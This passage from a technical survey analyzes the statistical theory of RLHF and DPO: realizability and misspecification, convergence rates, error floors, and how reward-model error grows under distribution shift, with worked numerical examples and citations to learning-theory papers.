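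They show that a pessimistic learner has an unregularized gap of order (Λ/γ)√(d/n), where Λ measures how well the compared responses cover the features of the best policy. They also prove that no learner can beat Λ√(d/n) by more than a constant factor on every problem with a given Λ, so the rate is optimal for linear rewards up to the factor 1/γ.

The same paper gives a problem with four responses and a linear, realizable reward where the ordinary, non-pessimistic policy, which maximizes r̂, has an expected gap of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic learner's gap shrinks like 1/√n. Realizability makes r̂ accurate where there are data, but a learner that takes the response with the highest estimate can still pick one that the data hardly cover. Zhu and colleagues interpret their result as a rationale for penalties that keep the policy near π_ref.

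The setup resembles language models less than it may seem. Zhu and colleagues have in mind the features that a pretrained network computes just before its last layer. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, kept training these features while fitting the reward, but Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed to simplify the analysis, as they note in a footnote. They therefore assume realizability for a particular set of features that nobody chose with the comparisons in mind.

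Nika and colleagues derive their rates for RLHF and DPO assuming r* ∈ F, π* ∈ Π and exact optimization. With d_R reward features and d_P policy features, they bound the regularized gap by √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, up to coverage and logarithmic factors. To bound the unregularized gap, they add β KL(π_opt‖π_ref) to both, where π_opt is the policy with the highest expected reward. The penalty can lower the expected reward of π* below that of π_opt by at most this term, since otherwise π_opt would have a higher regularized value than π*. The term can be large. For example, if π_opt always gives a response that π_ref produces one time in 10,000, the divergence is 9.2, and at β = 0.1 the term is 0.92 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

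So β should shrink as data accumulate, but the DPO bound has β in its denominator. Nika and colleagues balance the two terms by setting β to about √(d_P/n). The DPO bound then becomes √(d_P/n), which has the same power of n as the RLHF bound, so the comparison depends on the dimensions. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the expression is 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

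The fast version of step 5 also gives the two-stage procedure a 1/n bound on the regularized gap if coverage is good and the second stage can output the normalized version of π_ref exp(r̂/β). The different powers of n at a fixed β are therefore not by themselves an advantage of DPO. In a linear class, log|F| becomes d_R log n, so the two-stage bound is of order d_R log n/(βn).

### Faster rates from better data

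In the fast bound, the coverage constant C multiplies everything. To halve the gap a learner must double n, and if C is 1,000 it pays for poor coverage a thousandfold each time. Zhao and colleagues remove this multiplication by collecting data twice. Their learner fits a first reward model to responses from π_ref, computes the policy that is optimal for it, and draws the remaining responses from that policy. The number of comparisons it needs is of order

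max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ) · log|F|

for a regularized gap of ε, where D is their measure of coverage based on disagreements within F. Only the second term depends on ε. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the terms are 10,000 and 100,000, while a bound in which coverage multiplies the rest, D²/(βε), would be 10 million. The paper assumes that F contains r* and has a lower bound to match: for ε below β and small enough, some problem forces every algorithm to use on the order of log|F|/(βε) samples. Even with the truth in the class, then, 1/ε is the best possible dependence.

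The second batch helps because it comes from a policy that already resembles π*, so it contains the responses π* would give. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when a learner repeats this process many times in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In on-policy DPO, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, an annotator labels them, and the DPO loss on that batch determines the next policy. Each update brings the policy closer to π*. This improves the next batch's coverage, which makes the next update more accurate.

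They use linear softmax policies, π_θ ∝ π_ref exp(θᵀφ), and assume that π* is one of them, with weights θ* in a ball of radius R. They also assume that the features vary in every direction under π*, and that coverage does not worsen too irregularly with distance from π*. Their coverage number, also written C, measures how much more the features vary under π* than under the data-generating policy, for the worst such policy within distance R of π*. It can be as large as e^(2R). By their account, on-policy DPO needs about C log(1/ε) comparisons to find θ* to within ε. Any learner that sees only pairs from the initial policy needs about C/ε² in the worst case. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the two counts are about 30,000 and 4 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

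Here ε is a distance between weights, and the regularized gap is proportional to ε² when ε is small. In terms of the gap, the offline count is C/gap, which agrees with the 1/n rate in step 5. The count of C log(1/ε) cannot hold for every ε at a fixed C, because each label is a noisy choice between two responses. Even ideally chosen pairs need on the order of 1/ε² labels to fix a weight to within ε, just as it takes that many tosses to estimate the bias of a coin. At C = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, C log(1/ε) is about 69,000 but 1/ε² is a million. The result therefore describes how a learner overcomes bad coverage when coverage is the main limit on its accuracy. Kim and colleagues get faster rates for learners that observe differences in reward directly, because those observations have no labeling noise.

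Realizability matters more here than in the offline case because the improvement from round to round relies on the policies approaching π*, which they cannot do if π* lies outside the class. Kim and colleagues remark that their results would then include an additive error term.

### Why theorists assume it

Some restriction on the reward is unavoidable, since a table of rewards cannot generalize to new responses. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) assume a linear reward for this reason in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. This is a good reason to restrict the reward to a class of functions, but a weaker one to assume that the class contains r* exactly. Theorists could instead ask only for the best function in the class, but known hardness results show that in some settings with many steps, no efficient learner can achieve even that. Realizability rules out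 the problems behind these results.

Realizability also isolates the effect of limited data. It removes approximation error, so any gap left after exact optimization comes from having too few comparisons or the wrong ones. A theorist can then ask how much a second batch of comparisons helps, or what pessimism adds, without the answer depending on how a particular network fails to fit r*. Differences between on-policy and offline learners would be much harder to interpret if each also converged to a different wrong policy.

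If r* ∈ F and π* ∈ Π, RLHF and DPO both approach π* as data grow, given coverage, and differ only in how many comparisons they need. Nika and colleagues can therefore judge the two methods by d_R and d_P. When one of the classes is too small, the methods may converge to different policies, and a faster rate is no advantage if it leads to the worse one.

Fast rates also depend on the assumption. Step 2 used the fact that the mean of √(P_r/P_r*) is at most 1 when choices come from P_r*. If r* is not in F, the natural substitute is r̃, the best candidate in the class, but the choices still come from P_r*, so the mean of √(P_r/P_r̃) can exceed 1. The argument that wrong candidates fall behind exponentially fast then fails, and so does the general proof that h²(r̂) approaches its limit at rate 1/n.

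Realizability simplifies the analysis in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, by Li, Yi and colleagues (2026). They object that the usual proofs require strong coverage and treat the second stage as an exact maximization. They study gradient ascent on the regularized value instead, for a learner that observes true rewards on a sample of n prompts. But they still list a linear, realizable r* among their "standard regularity assumptions", so their policy class contains π*. They bound the gap of the empirical optimum by order 1/√n, up to logarithms. Under their strongest coverage condition, they also prove that once n passes a threshold, the true weights are with high probability the only stationary point in the region they consider, so a finite sample of prompts determines them exactly. This is possible because the weights that produce π* are optimal for every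 prompt separately, and therefore for any sample of prompts. If the class lacked π*, the best weights would generally differ from prompt to prompt, and the solution would depend on which prompts were sampled.

Finally, one can defend the assumption as nearly true. With enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. On this view, a language model with billions of weights comes so close to containing r* or π* that the difference is negligible next to the noise in human choices. This defence is reasonable up to a point. Small violations do little harm in step 1, where a shortfall of 0.0001 per comparison adds only 0.00005 to the bound on h²(r̂).

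But the size of the class also appears in the bound. A reward model with 6 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, has up to 2^(96 billion) possible settings, so log|F| is about 67 billion. The bound in step 2 therefore drops below 1, the largest possible value of h², only with more than about 67 billion comparisons. Such a model may need less data than this, since counting every setting of the weights ignores how training selects among them, and theorists have finer measures of the size of a class. But if we justify realizability by using the largest networks, this proof no longer gives a useful bound. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by training only the last layer. With a few thousand weights, the bound becomes informative at realistic n, but r* must then be linear in features that were fixed before the comparisons were collected.

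## Without it: a different limit, an error floor and a slower rate

When F does not contain r* (misspecification), the learner normally converges to the wrong reward function, and its policy keeps a gap from optimal that more comparisons cannot close. The learner may also need more data to get near the best function in F, but only if F has a certain shape.

### A different limit

Take again the learner whose reward models are linear in length, while people like medium answers best. Suppose one prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0.5. The learner's rewards have the form w × length. People choose by the Bradley–Terry model, and the developers compare the three pairs equally often. As n grows, the loss L(r) approaches

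E[ H(P*) ] + E[ KL(P*‖P_r) ],

where the averages run over the pairs in the data, P* is the true distribution of the choice for a pair and P_r is the distribution that r predicts. The entropy H(P*) measures how random people's choices are, and no reward model can change it. Maximum likelihood therefore ends at the reward function whose predicted choices have the smallest average divergence from the true ones. This function is the pseudo-true model, r̃.

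In the example, r̃ has slope w = 0.24, so it gives the short, medium and long answers rewards of 0, 0.24 and 0.48 and ranks the long answer first. If the developers compared only short with medium answers, the slope would be 1, and if they compared only medium with long ones, it would be −0.5. The choice of pairs affects how quickly the learner finds r* under realizability, provided the pairs suffice to identify it, but under misspecification it also affects which function the learner finds.

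The standard reference for this result is Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982). White shows that the estimator has a well-defined limit, which may or may not be right about a particular quantity of interest. Here the limit predicts that people prefer long answers to short ones 61.7 percent of the time, close to the true figure of 62.2 percent. But it predicts that they prefer long answers to medium ones 55.9 percent of the time, when the true figure is 37.8 percent.

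Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extends Andersen's 1970 results to misspecified models of one variable given others. Reward learning has this form, since the loss models people's choices given a pair and not how the developers sampled the pair. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) applies the same idea to DPO, whose limit is also a projection of r* that depends on how often each pair occurs.

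The spread of the estimate around its limit changes too. Let x be the difference in length within a pair, and let o be 1 if the person chose the longer answer and 0 otherwise. For large n the estimated slope has a variance of about B/(A²n), with

A = E[ x² σ′(w̃x) ] and B = E[ x² (o − σ(w̃x))² ],

where w̃ is the pseudo-true slope and σ′ the slope of the logistic function. With several weights, A and B are matrices and the formula is A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich variance because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. Under realizability A equals B, and the variance reduces to the textbook 1/(An).

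In the length example the two formulas agree to within 1 percent, but they can differ a great deal. Suppose 90 percent of pairs differ by 1 in the feature and by 2 in true reward, while the other 10 percent differ by 5 in the feature and by 1 in true reward. In the second group, the fitted model then gives the preferred response a 99 percent chance of being chosen, although people choose it only 73 percent of the time. The true variance of the slope is about four times the textbook value, so a textbook confidence interval is about half as wide as it should be. White accordingly warns that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification. A pessimistic learner that relies on the textbook formula has the same problem, because its set of plausible rewards may be too narrow to contain even r̃.

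A wrong reward function matters because of the policy it leads to. The table shows regularized values for the length example, assuming that the learner has unlimited data and the reference policy gives each answer with probability 1/3.

| Policy | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| π*, the best of all policies | 0.582 | 0.891 |
| Best policy that comes from a linear reward | 0.517 | 0.557 |
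| π_ref | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Policy from the pseudo-true reward | 0.516 | 0.461 |

At β = 0.1, the learned policy has a lower J than the reference policy. It gives the long answer 91 percent of the time, which raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.54, but the KL penalty is larger than this gain. A linear reward with a slope of 0.07 would have led to a much better policy. Maximum likelihood does not select this slope because it fits the choice probabilities, and neither β nor J appears in its loss. The pseudo-true model is therefore the best in its class for predicting choices, but not necessarily for training a policy.

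### The floor

The error floor is the gap that remains with unlimited data. We can bound it if the learner ends with a reward r̃ that, after a suitable shift for each prompt, is within ε of r* for every prompt and response, and if the second stage can output any policy.

A learner that maximizes expected reward under r̃ with no KL penalty loses at most 2ε in true expected reward compared with the best policy. For any policy, the expected reward under r̃ differs from the true one by at most ε, so the learner can lose up to ε because r̃ undervalues the best policy and up to another ε because r̃ overvalues the policy the learner picks. This bound cannot be improved. If two responses have true rewards 0.6 and 0.4 and r̃ gives both 0.5, then ε is 0.1, and a learner that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 0.2.

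The same argument bounds the regularized gap by 2ε when the learner includes the penalty, since the penalty does not depend on the reward. (The unregularized gap of this penalized policy can be larger, by up to the β KL(π_opt‖π_ref) that Nika and colleagues add.) For the regularized gap, however, the KL identity often gives a much smaller bound. Let π̃ ∝ π_ref exp(r̃/β) be the learned policy and let g = r̃ − r*. Then π* ∝ π̃ exp(−g/β), and for each prompt

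KL(π̃‖π*) = log E[ exp( −(g − ḡ)/β ) ],

where the average is over responses from π̃, and ḡ is the average of g over the same responses. The exponent has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 2ε/β. Hoeffding's lemma covers this situation: if X has mean zero and lies in an interval of length ℓ, then log E[exp(X)] is at most ℓ²/8. So the divergence is at most ε²/(2β²), and multiplying by β gives

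J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ ε²/(2β).

The quadratic bound is smaller than 2ε when β > ε/4. The next table uses ε = 0.1, so the two bounds cross at β = 0.025. The last column gives the largest gap that any reference policy and any error of this size can produce.

| β | ε²/(2β) | 2ε | Largest possible regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.160 |

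With a strong penalty, an error of 0.1 in the reward barely worsens the policy, because the policy depends only weakly on the reward. Halving ε cuts the quadratic bound to a quarter. With a very weak penalty, the policy puts almost all its probability on the response that scores highest under r̃, and halving ε only halves the bound.

In the length example, r̃ is within 0.38 of r* after the best shift. At β = 1, the quadratic bound is 0.072 and the actual gap is 0.066. At β = 0.1, the two bounds are looser but still the right order of magnitude: they are 0.72 and 0.76, and the actual gap is 0.43.

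The floor can matter even when ε looks small. In the finite-class example from the realizable proof, with β = 0.1, a million comparisons brought the bound on the gap down to 0.019. A reward error of ε = 0.06 gives a floor bound of 0.018. Ten million comparisons would reduce the estimation part of the bound to 0.0019 but leave the floor part at 0.018.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a bound with a floor of the same order for a learner that starts without data. In each round their learner fits a reward function by least squares to the noisy rewards it has seen. It then adds a bonus to responses whose reward is still uncertain, plus an allowance for misspecification, and samples a response from the policy that is optimal for this inflated reward. If some function in the class is within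 ε of r* everywhere, the regularized gaps over T rounds add up to at most the order of

( d log(N T/δ) + T ε² )/β,

where N is the number of functions in the class, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d measures how often two functions that agree on past data can still disagree on a new response. Per round, the part that comes from limited data shrinks roughly like 1/T, and ε²/β remains. With ε = 0 the bound reduces to the known one for the realizable case.

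Three features limit what this result implies for RLHF. First, the learner must know ε in advance or run a further procedure that tries several values. Second, the learner observes rewards instead of comparisons, and Hong and colleagues leave preference data to future work. Third, for problems with H steps, the error floor is of order H³ε²/β per episode, where ε now bounds the error of the value functions at each step. With ten steps, H³ is 1,000, but they do not show that this factor is unavoidable. They list a better dependence on H as an open question.

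The derivation of ε²/(2β) also assumed that the learner ends with a function within ε of r* everywhere. Even if F contains such a function, maximum likelihood may not find it, because the pseudo-true model is only the closest on average over the data. For ordinary prediction problems, *Robust Linear Predictions* (2022) bounds a predictor's risk by terms that shrink with n plus a term proportional to the average misspecification under the data distribution. This is enough when the predictor is used on the same distribution. But a policy trained on r̃ produces its own responses, so a small average error on the data does not by itself give a small floor.

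### When the approach slows down

Without realizability, the learner can also approach its limit more slowly, even when F contains only two reward functions. Suppose the developers repeatedly compare one pair of responses, y₁ and y₂. One reward function predicts that people prefer y₁ with probability 0.6, and the other predicts 0.4. The true probability is 0.5 + δ, with δ between 0 and 0.1, so the first function is the better one. Maximum likelihood picks it exactly when y₁ wins more than half of the comparisons.

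For small δ, the chance that y₁ fails to win a majority is about Φ(−2δ√n), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Reducing this chance to 5 percent takes about 0.68/δ² comparisons, which is about 6,800 for δ = 0.01 and 680,000 for δ = 0.001. If the true win probability is 0.6, which the class contains, the chance of a wrong choice is at most exp(−0.02n), or about two in a billion after 1,000 comparisons.

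For any fixed δ above zero, the chance of a wrong choice also eventually falls exponentially, as exp(−2nδ²). The slow rate appears when a single bound must cover every possible truth. A wrong choice raises the expected log loss by 0.81δ, so the average excess loss is about 0.81δ Φ(−2δ√n). For a given n, this excess peaks at 0.069/√n, when δ is about 0.38/√n, because a larger δ makes wrong choices less likely and a smaller δ reduces the loss each one adds.

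If the class also contains every probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner can report the observed share, and its average excess loss is about 1/(2n).

| Comparisons | Excess loss with 0.4 and 0.6 only, worst δ | Excess loss with everything in between |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.00069 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000069 | 0.0000005 |

The larger class learns faster here, although a richer class usually needs more data. Learning theorists attribute the small class's slowness to near-ties between members that disagree. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) identifies the same cause in classification problems, where two almost-best classifiers give different answers on a large share of inputs. To choose between two candidates, a learner averages the difference in their losses over the data. In the example, this difference is either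 plus or minus 0.405 on every comparison, but its mean is only 0.81δ. As the tie gets closer, the mean approaches zero while the noise stays the same.

The slow rate adds little log loss in this example. When δ is near 0, both members have a divergence of about 0.020 from the truth, however much data the learner has. The part of the loss that shrinks like 1/√n is smaller than this floor after about a dozen comparisons. A wrong choice could matter more in a richer problem, because two reward functions that fit the compared pairs equally well can rank other responses very differently.

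### Why convex classes keep the fast rate

Filling in the class made it contain the truth, so the table alone doesn't show whether realizability or the shape of the class restored the fast rate. Shape is enough if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. If two members of a convex class were far apart and both nearly the best, their average would also be in the class, and under a strictly curved loss it would do better than both. Members that are nearly the best must therefore be close together.

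The argument takes two lines for rewards that are linear in fixed features with bounded weights, which form a convex class. Write Δ_r for the difference in reward that r gives to the two responses in a pair, and let L now be the expected loss. Since r̃ minimizes L over a convex class, moving from r̃ towards another member r cannot reduce the loss at first, and the curvature of the logistic loss then makes it rise:

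L(r) − L(r̃) ≥ E[ (Δ_r − Δ_r̃)² ]/(2κ),

where κ is again 1 divided by the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences. The loss on a single comparison changes by at most |Δ_r − Δ_r̃|. So the mean square of the difference in loss is at most 2κ times its mean, and the noise shrinks as the tie gets closer. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, discuss this relation, the Bernstein property, and note that convex classes have it under strongly convex losses even if the best possible predictor lies outside the class. *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019) gives the resulting rate for classes with a fixed number of parameters as 1/n, up to logarithms.

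A learner with linear rewards therefore approaches r̃ as fast as it would approach r* under realizability, up to constants. The constant still includes κ, so it is large when rewards have a wide range.

A second version of the argument repairs the realizable proof directly, which broke down because the mean of √(P_r/P_r̃) can exceed 1. Suppose that the set of predicted choice distributions is convex. Mixing a little of P_r into P_r̃ then gives another member of the set, so it cannot lower the expected log loss. Differentiating with respect to the amount of P_r in the mixture gives

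E[ P_r(o)/P_r̃(o) ] ≤ 1,

where o is a choice from the true distribution. The mean of the square root is then at most 1 as well, and wrong candidates again fall behind exponentially fast. van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, credit this result to a 1999 thesis by Li. It does not cover linear rewards, because the average of two logistic predictions is usually not the prediction of any linear reward. For them the argument from curvature is the one that applies.

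Van Erven and colleagues weaken the inequality to what they call the central condition, in which some power η above 0 satisfies

E[ (P_r(o)/P_r̃(o))^η ] ≤ 1 for every r in the class.

For bounded losses and finite classes, they prove that this condition gives a 1/n rate and that looser versions give rates between 1/√n and 1/n. Their examples include a class of two symmetric probabilities, such as 0.4 and 0.6. For that pair, the largest η that works is about 10δ. It is 1 when the truth is 0.6 and about 0.1 when the truth is 0.51, and no positive η works at 0.5. They also cite a 2008 result by Mendelson that, for non-convex classes, a learner that minimizes the loss on the data has no fast bound that holds for every distribution. Faster bounds are possible for particular distributions, as the example shows for any fixed δ.

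A learner can converge quickly to the wrong limit, even when its class is very large. *Global risk bounds and adaptation in univariate convex regression* (2013) studies a learner that fits a convex curve to data whose true curve need not be convex. If the true curve is concave, the best convex approximation is a straight line. The squared distance from the fitted curve to this line shrinks as fast as it would for a model with only a few parameters, up to a logarithmic factor.

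A learner can also avoid the slow rate by using a predictor outside its class. Van Erven and colleagues describe methods that combine the predictions of several members and reach 1/n on average in some problems where any method confined to the class can do no better than 1/√n. In the two-member example, averaging the two predictions gives 0.5, which is closer to the truth than either member when δ is small, so the error floor is lower too. For reward models, this approach would mean averaging the choice probabilities of an ensemble instead of selecting one network.

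The 1/n rate in these results applies to the log loss, but the value of the policy, J, can converge more slowly. J is flat at its maximum, so near π* a small error in the reward changes J in proportion to the square of the error. The policy that comes from r̃ is usually not at the maximum, so a small error there changes J in proportion to the error itself. In the length example at β = 0.1, raising the slope by 0.01 lowers J by about 0.0055. With 10,000 comparisons the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.014, so J typically varies by about 0.008 around its limit of 0.461. With a million comparisons it varies by 0.0008. The variation shrinks like 1/√n even though the class is convex, and J can land above or below its limit because an error that lowers the slope improves the policy.

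### Which case neural networks resemble

Strictly speaking, neural networks belong to the non-convex case. A network twice as wide can compute the average of two networks' outputs, but in general no network of the original size can. Bartlett and colleagues describe deep learning as a family of highly nonlinear models. Gopalan and colleagues similarly describe the implicit rewards of a policy class in DPO as a curved surface within the space of all rewards.

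But a curved surface looks flat from close up. Bartlett and colleagues review results on a "linear regime", in which gradient descent changes the weights so little that a linear approximation around the starting point describes all of training. Two-layer networks are in this regime if they are wide enough and start from a suitable point. The functions that training can reach then nearly form a linear class, which is convex. Gopalan and colleagues likewise show that the surface of implicit rewards is nearly flat around π_ref when β is large, because the policy stays close to where it started.

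How well convex theory fits a reward model therefore depends on how much training changes the model. If the developers train only the last layer, as Zhu and colleagues assume, the class is exactly linear and the fast rate towards r̃ holds. If they train every layer but the network changes little, the theory holds approximately. If the features themselves change substantially, the theory does not guarantee a 1/n rate for every possible truth. Bartlett and colleagues point out that starting with smaller weights, which is perhaps more realistic, leads to behavior that the linear approximation does not capture.

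A non-convex class can have the slow rate but doesn't have to. The slow rate would require two networks that both have nearly the lowest possible loss but predict different choices on a sizable share of the comparisons. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function don't count, because their losses are identical. The rates of van Erven and colleagues also assume that the class is not too large, and Bartlett and colleagues observe that the usual arguments about uniform convergence don't cover networks that fit noisy training data almost perfectly. Neither 1/n nor 1/√n is therefore an established rate for a large reward model with all its layers in training. The bounds of 2ε and ε²/(2β) don't depend on the shape of the class, but they require a reward error of at most ε on every response that the policy might give.

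## How approximation error grows under distribution shift and exploration

The floors of 2ε and ε²/(2β) require a reward model within ε of r* on every response, not just on average over the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call this requirement unrealistic in *The Importance of Online Data*, because a supervised learner can at best be accurate on average over its training distribution.

### A rare error that becomes common

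Suppose 99 percent of π_ref's responses to a prompt are ordinary answers with a true reward of 0.5, and the other 1 percent are confident false answers with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the false ones a reward of 1. It is wrong by 1 on 1 percent of the data, so its mean squared error is 0.01.

This mistake barely affects the training loss, because only about 2 percent of the compared pairs contain one answer of each kind. In those pairs, people choose the false answer 37.8 percent of the time, while the model predicts 62.2 percent. Averaged over all pairs, the mistake adds 0.0024 to a loss of about 0.69. If the model class is too small, minimizing the loss could easily produce this mistake when doing so improves the fit on other pairs.

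The second stage then maximizes the learned reward:

| β | Share of false answers | True expected reward | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.492 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 0.445 | 0.087 |
| 0.1 | 60.0% | 0.200 | 0.508 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.725 |

At β = 0.1, the reward model is wrong on 60 percent of the policy's outputs, so its mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.60. The policy's regularized value is −0.01, compared with 0.495 for the reference policy.

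### The density ratio as a multiplier

As in the realizable proof, a policy that gives no response more than C times as often as π_ref has a mean squared reward error of at most C times the one on the data. The example attains this bound. At β = 0.1 the policy gives each false answer 60 times as often as π_ref, and the mean squared error grows by exactly that factor. Let s be the root-mean-square error on the data, after the best shift for each prompt. If C bounds the ratio for both π* and the learned policy π̃, the argument from the realizable proof gives

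J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ 2√C · s.

Under realizability, s shrinks like 1/√n, so a learner can offset a ratio of 100 with 100 times as many comparisons. Under misspecification, s approaches a positive limit, so no number of comparisons can offset the factor √C.

Song and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for both DPO and RLHF. Their bounds have C in place of √C because they change the distribution of both responses in a pair at once. But the two methods need different coverage. DPO's loss constrains the policy only on responses in the data. Suppose π_ref never gives one of three possible responses, and the implicit rewards of the other two are both too low by 0.01. At β = 0.1, the policy then gives those two responses 9.5 percent less often than π* does, and the remaining probability goes to the third. The KL penalty for a response that π_ref never gives is infinite, so J is −∞ even though the error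 on the data is tiny. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is finite in practice. If π_ref gives the third response with probability 10⁻¹², that response adds about 0.24 to the penalty.

The second stage of RLHF computes the penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty accounts for such a response. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, Song and colleagues show that the resulting policy's divergence from π_ref is at most 2R′/β. Their bound for RLHF therefore needs coverage only of policies within that divergence of π_ref.

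But a small divergence doesn't imply a small density ratio. A policy that gives one response 10 percent of the time when π_ref gives it 4.5 times in a million, and otherwise follows π_ref, has a divergence of only 0.9 but a ratio of about 22,000. Measured divergences are also much larger. Song and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize posts in at most 53 tokens, and after DPO its divergence from the reference was 69. The divergence is an average of log-ratios, so the largest ratio is at least e⁶⁹, or about 10³⁰. When they added a penalty computed on fresh samples, the divergence fell to 49 and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones rose from 44 to 51 percent, but the largest ratio was still at least 10²¹. With ratios this large, the worst-case bound is useless, and the actual damage depends on whether the reward model misjudges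 the responses that the policy makes more likely.

### When the fitting method chooses the wrong function

In the example with false answers, the class may not have contained a better reward function. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that amplification can occur even when the class does contain one. They study a learner that predicts a number from an input and minimizes squared error on the training data. The test inputs come from a different distribution. The learner has no information about this distribution except that its density ratio to the training distribution is at most C. The correct prediction for each input is the same under both distributions, and some function in the class is within ε of it on every input.

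That function has a squared error of at most ε² on any test distribution. But least squares can choose a function whose test error is arbitrarily close to Cε², even with unlimited data and a class of two functions. Suppose ε = 0.05 and C = 100. One function is wrong by 0.05 on every input, so its mean squared error is 0.0025. The other is exactly right on 99 percent of the training data and wrong by 0.499 on the rest, so its mean squared error in training is 0.00249. Least squares picks the second. If all the test inputs come from the 1 percent where it is wrong, its mean squared error is 0.249, about 100 times the other function's.

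Amortila and colleagues propose an estimator that avoids this, called disagreement-based regression. It compares two functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. From the class it picks the f that minimizes

max over g of (1/n) Σ 1{ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ } · [ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ],

where yᵢ is the observed label for input xᵢ, g ranges over the same class, and the indicator 1{·} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 3ε = 0.15, the two functions in the example differ by less than τ on 99 percent of the data, so the small advantage of the second function there no longer counts. On the remaining 1 percent it is far worse, and the estimator picks the first.

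The general argument compares any f with the function f̄ that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Where f and f̄ differ by less than 3ε, f is within 4ε of the truth and contributes at most 16ε² to the test error. Where they differ by more, f has a larger error than f̄, so the data are evidence against f. The final bound is 17ε² plus a term of order C log(|F|/δ)/n. The density ratio C still multiplies the estimation error, which more data can reduce, but no longer multiplies the approximation error. With unlimited data, least squares guarantees an error of at most Cε², so the new bound is better only when C is above 17.

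Reward modeling can't adopt this estimator directly. The theorem concerns squared error on numerical labels. Amortila and colleagues also say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable, because the threshold makes the objective nonsmooth and nonconvex. The method also requires some function in the class to be accurate everywhere. If the class is accurate only on average over the training data, no method that outputs a member of the class can avoid amplification, since the class might contain only the second function.

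### Extrapolating from features

When density ratios are 10²¹ or more, a useful guarantee has to rely on generalizing from responses in the data to others with related features. Song and colleagues give an example with linear rewards in which DPO raises the probability of the best response even though the data never contain it. Because the reward is exactly linear, the data only have to vary in the relevant features.

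When the reward is only approximately linear, extrapolation magnifies the error. Suppose each response has a single feature, the learner models reward as w times that feature, and all the data concern responses with feature value 1, whose true reward is 0.05 above a known baseline. The learner has to predict the reward of a response with feature value 10. If the reward is exactly linear, the answer is 0.5. But the true reward could also be 0, since the function w = 0 would then be within ε = 0.05 of the truth on both responses. The data are the same in both cases, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.25, or five times ε, in one of them.

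Amortila and colleagues find the same division in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner must find a good policy from stored data. If density ratios are at most C, a version of their estimator gives an unregularized gap proportional to ε, compared with ε√C for the standard method. If the data cover only the features, known lower bounds imply that an error of order ε√C is unavoidable, where C now measures how much larger the relevant features are under the new policy than in the data (100 in the one-feature example). Feature coverage is the weaker of the two conditions, and the one that language models might satisfy.

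### Learners that choose their own data

When rewards are approximately linear, trying new responses helps with this problem up to a point, because the learner can collect data wherever its policy goes. In a misspecified linear bandit, each response a has a vector φ(a) of d features, and some linear function of those features is within ε of the true reward on all responses. The learner repeatedly chooses a response and observes its reward.

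The learner can reach an error of order ε√d at reasonable cost if it picks its trials well. A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960 provides a distribution ρ over responses for which

φ(a)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(a) ≤ d for every a, where V = Σ_b ρ(b) φ(b)φ(b)ᵀ.

Sample responses from ρ, often enough to average out any noise, and fit a linear function by least squares. The departures from linearity, each at most ε, then shift the prediction for a by at most

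ε Σ_b ρ(b) |φ(a)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(b)| ≤ ε √( φ(a)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(a) ) ≤ ε√d.

Every prediction is therefore within ε(1 + √d) of the truth, and the response with the highest prediction has a reward within 2ε(1 + √d) of the best. The distribution ρ needs to include at most d(d + 1)/2 different responses, however many exist.

Much greater accuracy can require exponentially many trials. Suppose a response consists of 100 yes-or-no decisions, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible responses. One hidden response has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. With 28,000 features, every response can have a feature vector of length 1 such that any two vectors have an inner product of at most 0.1 in absolute value, for example by choosing the signs of the entries at random. The linear function whose weights equal the features of the hidden response then predicts 1 for that response and between −0.1 and 0.1 for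 all the others, so the class is accurate to within ε = 0.1 everywhere. But trying a wrong response returns 0 and rules out only that response, so the learner needs about 10³⁰/2 trials on average.

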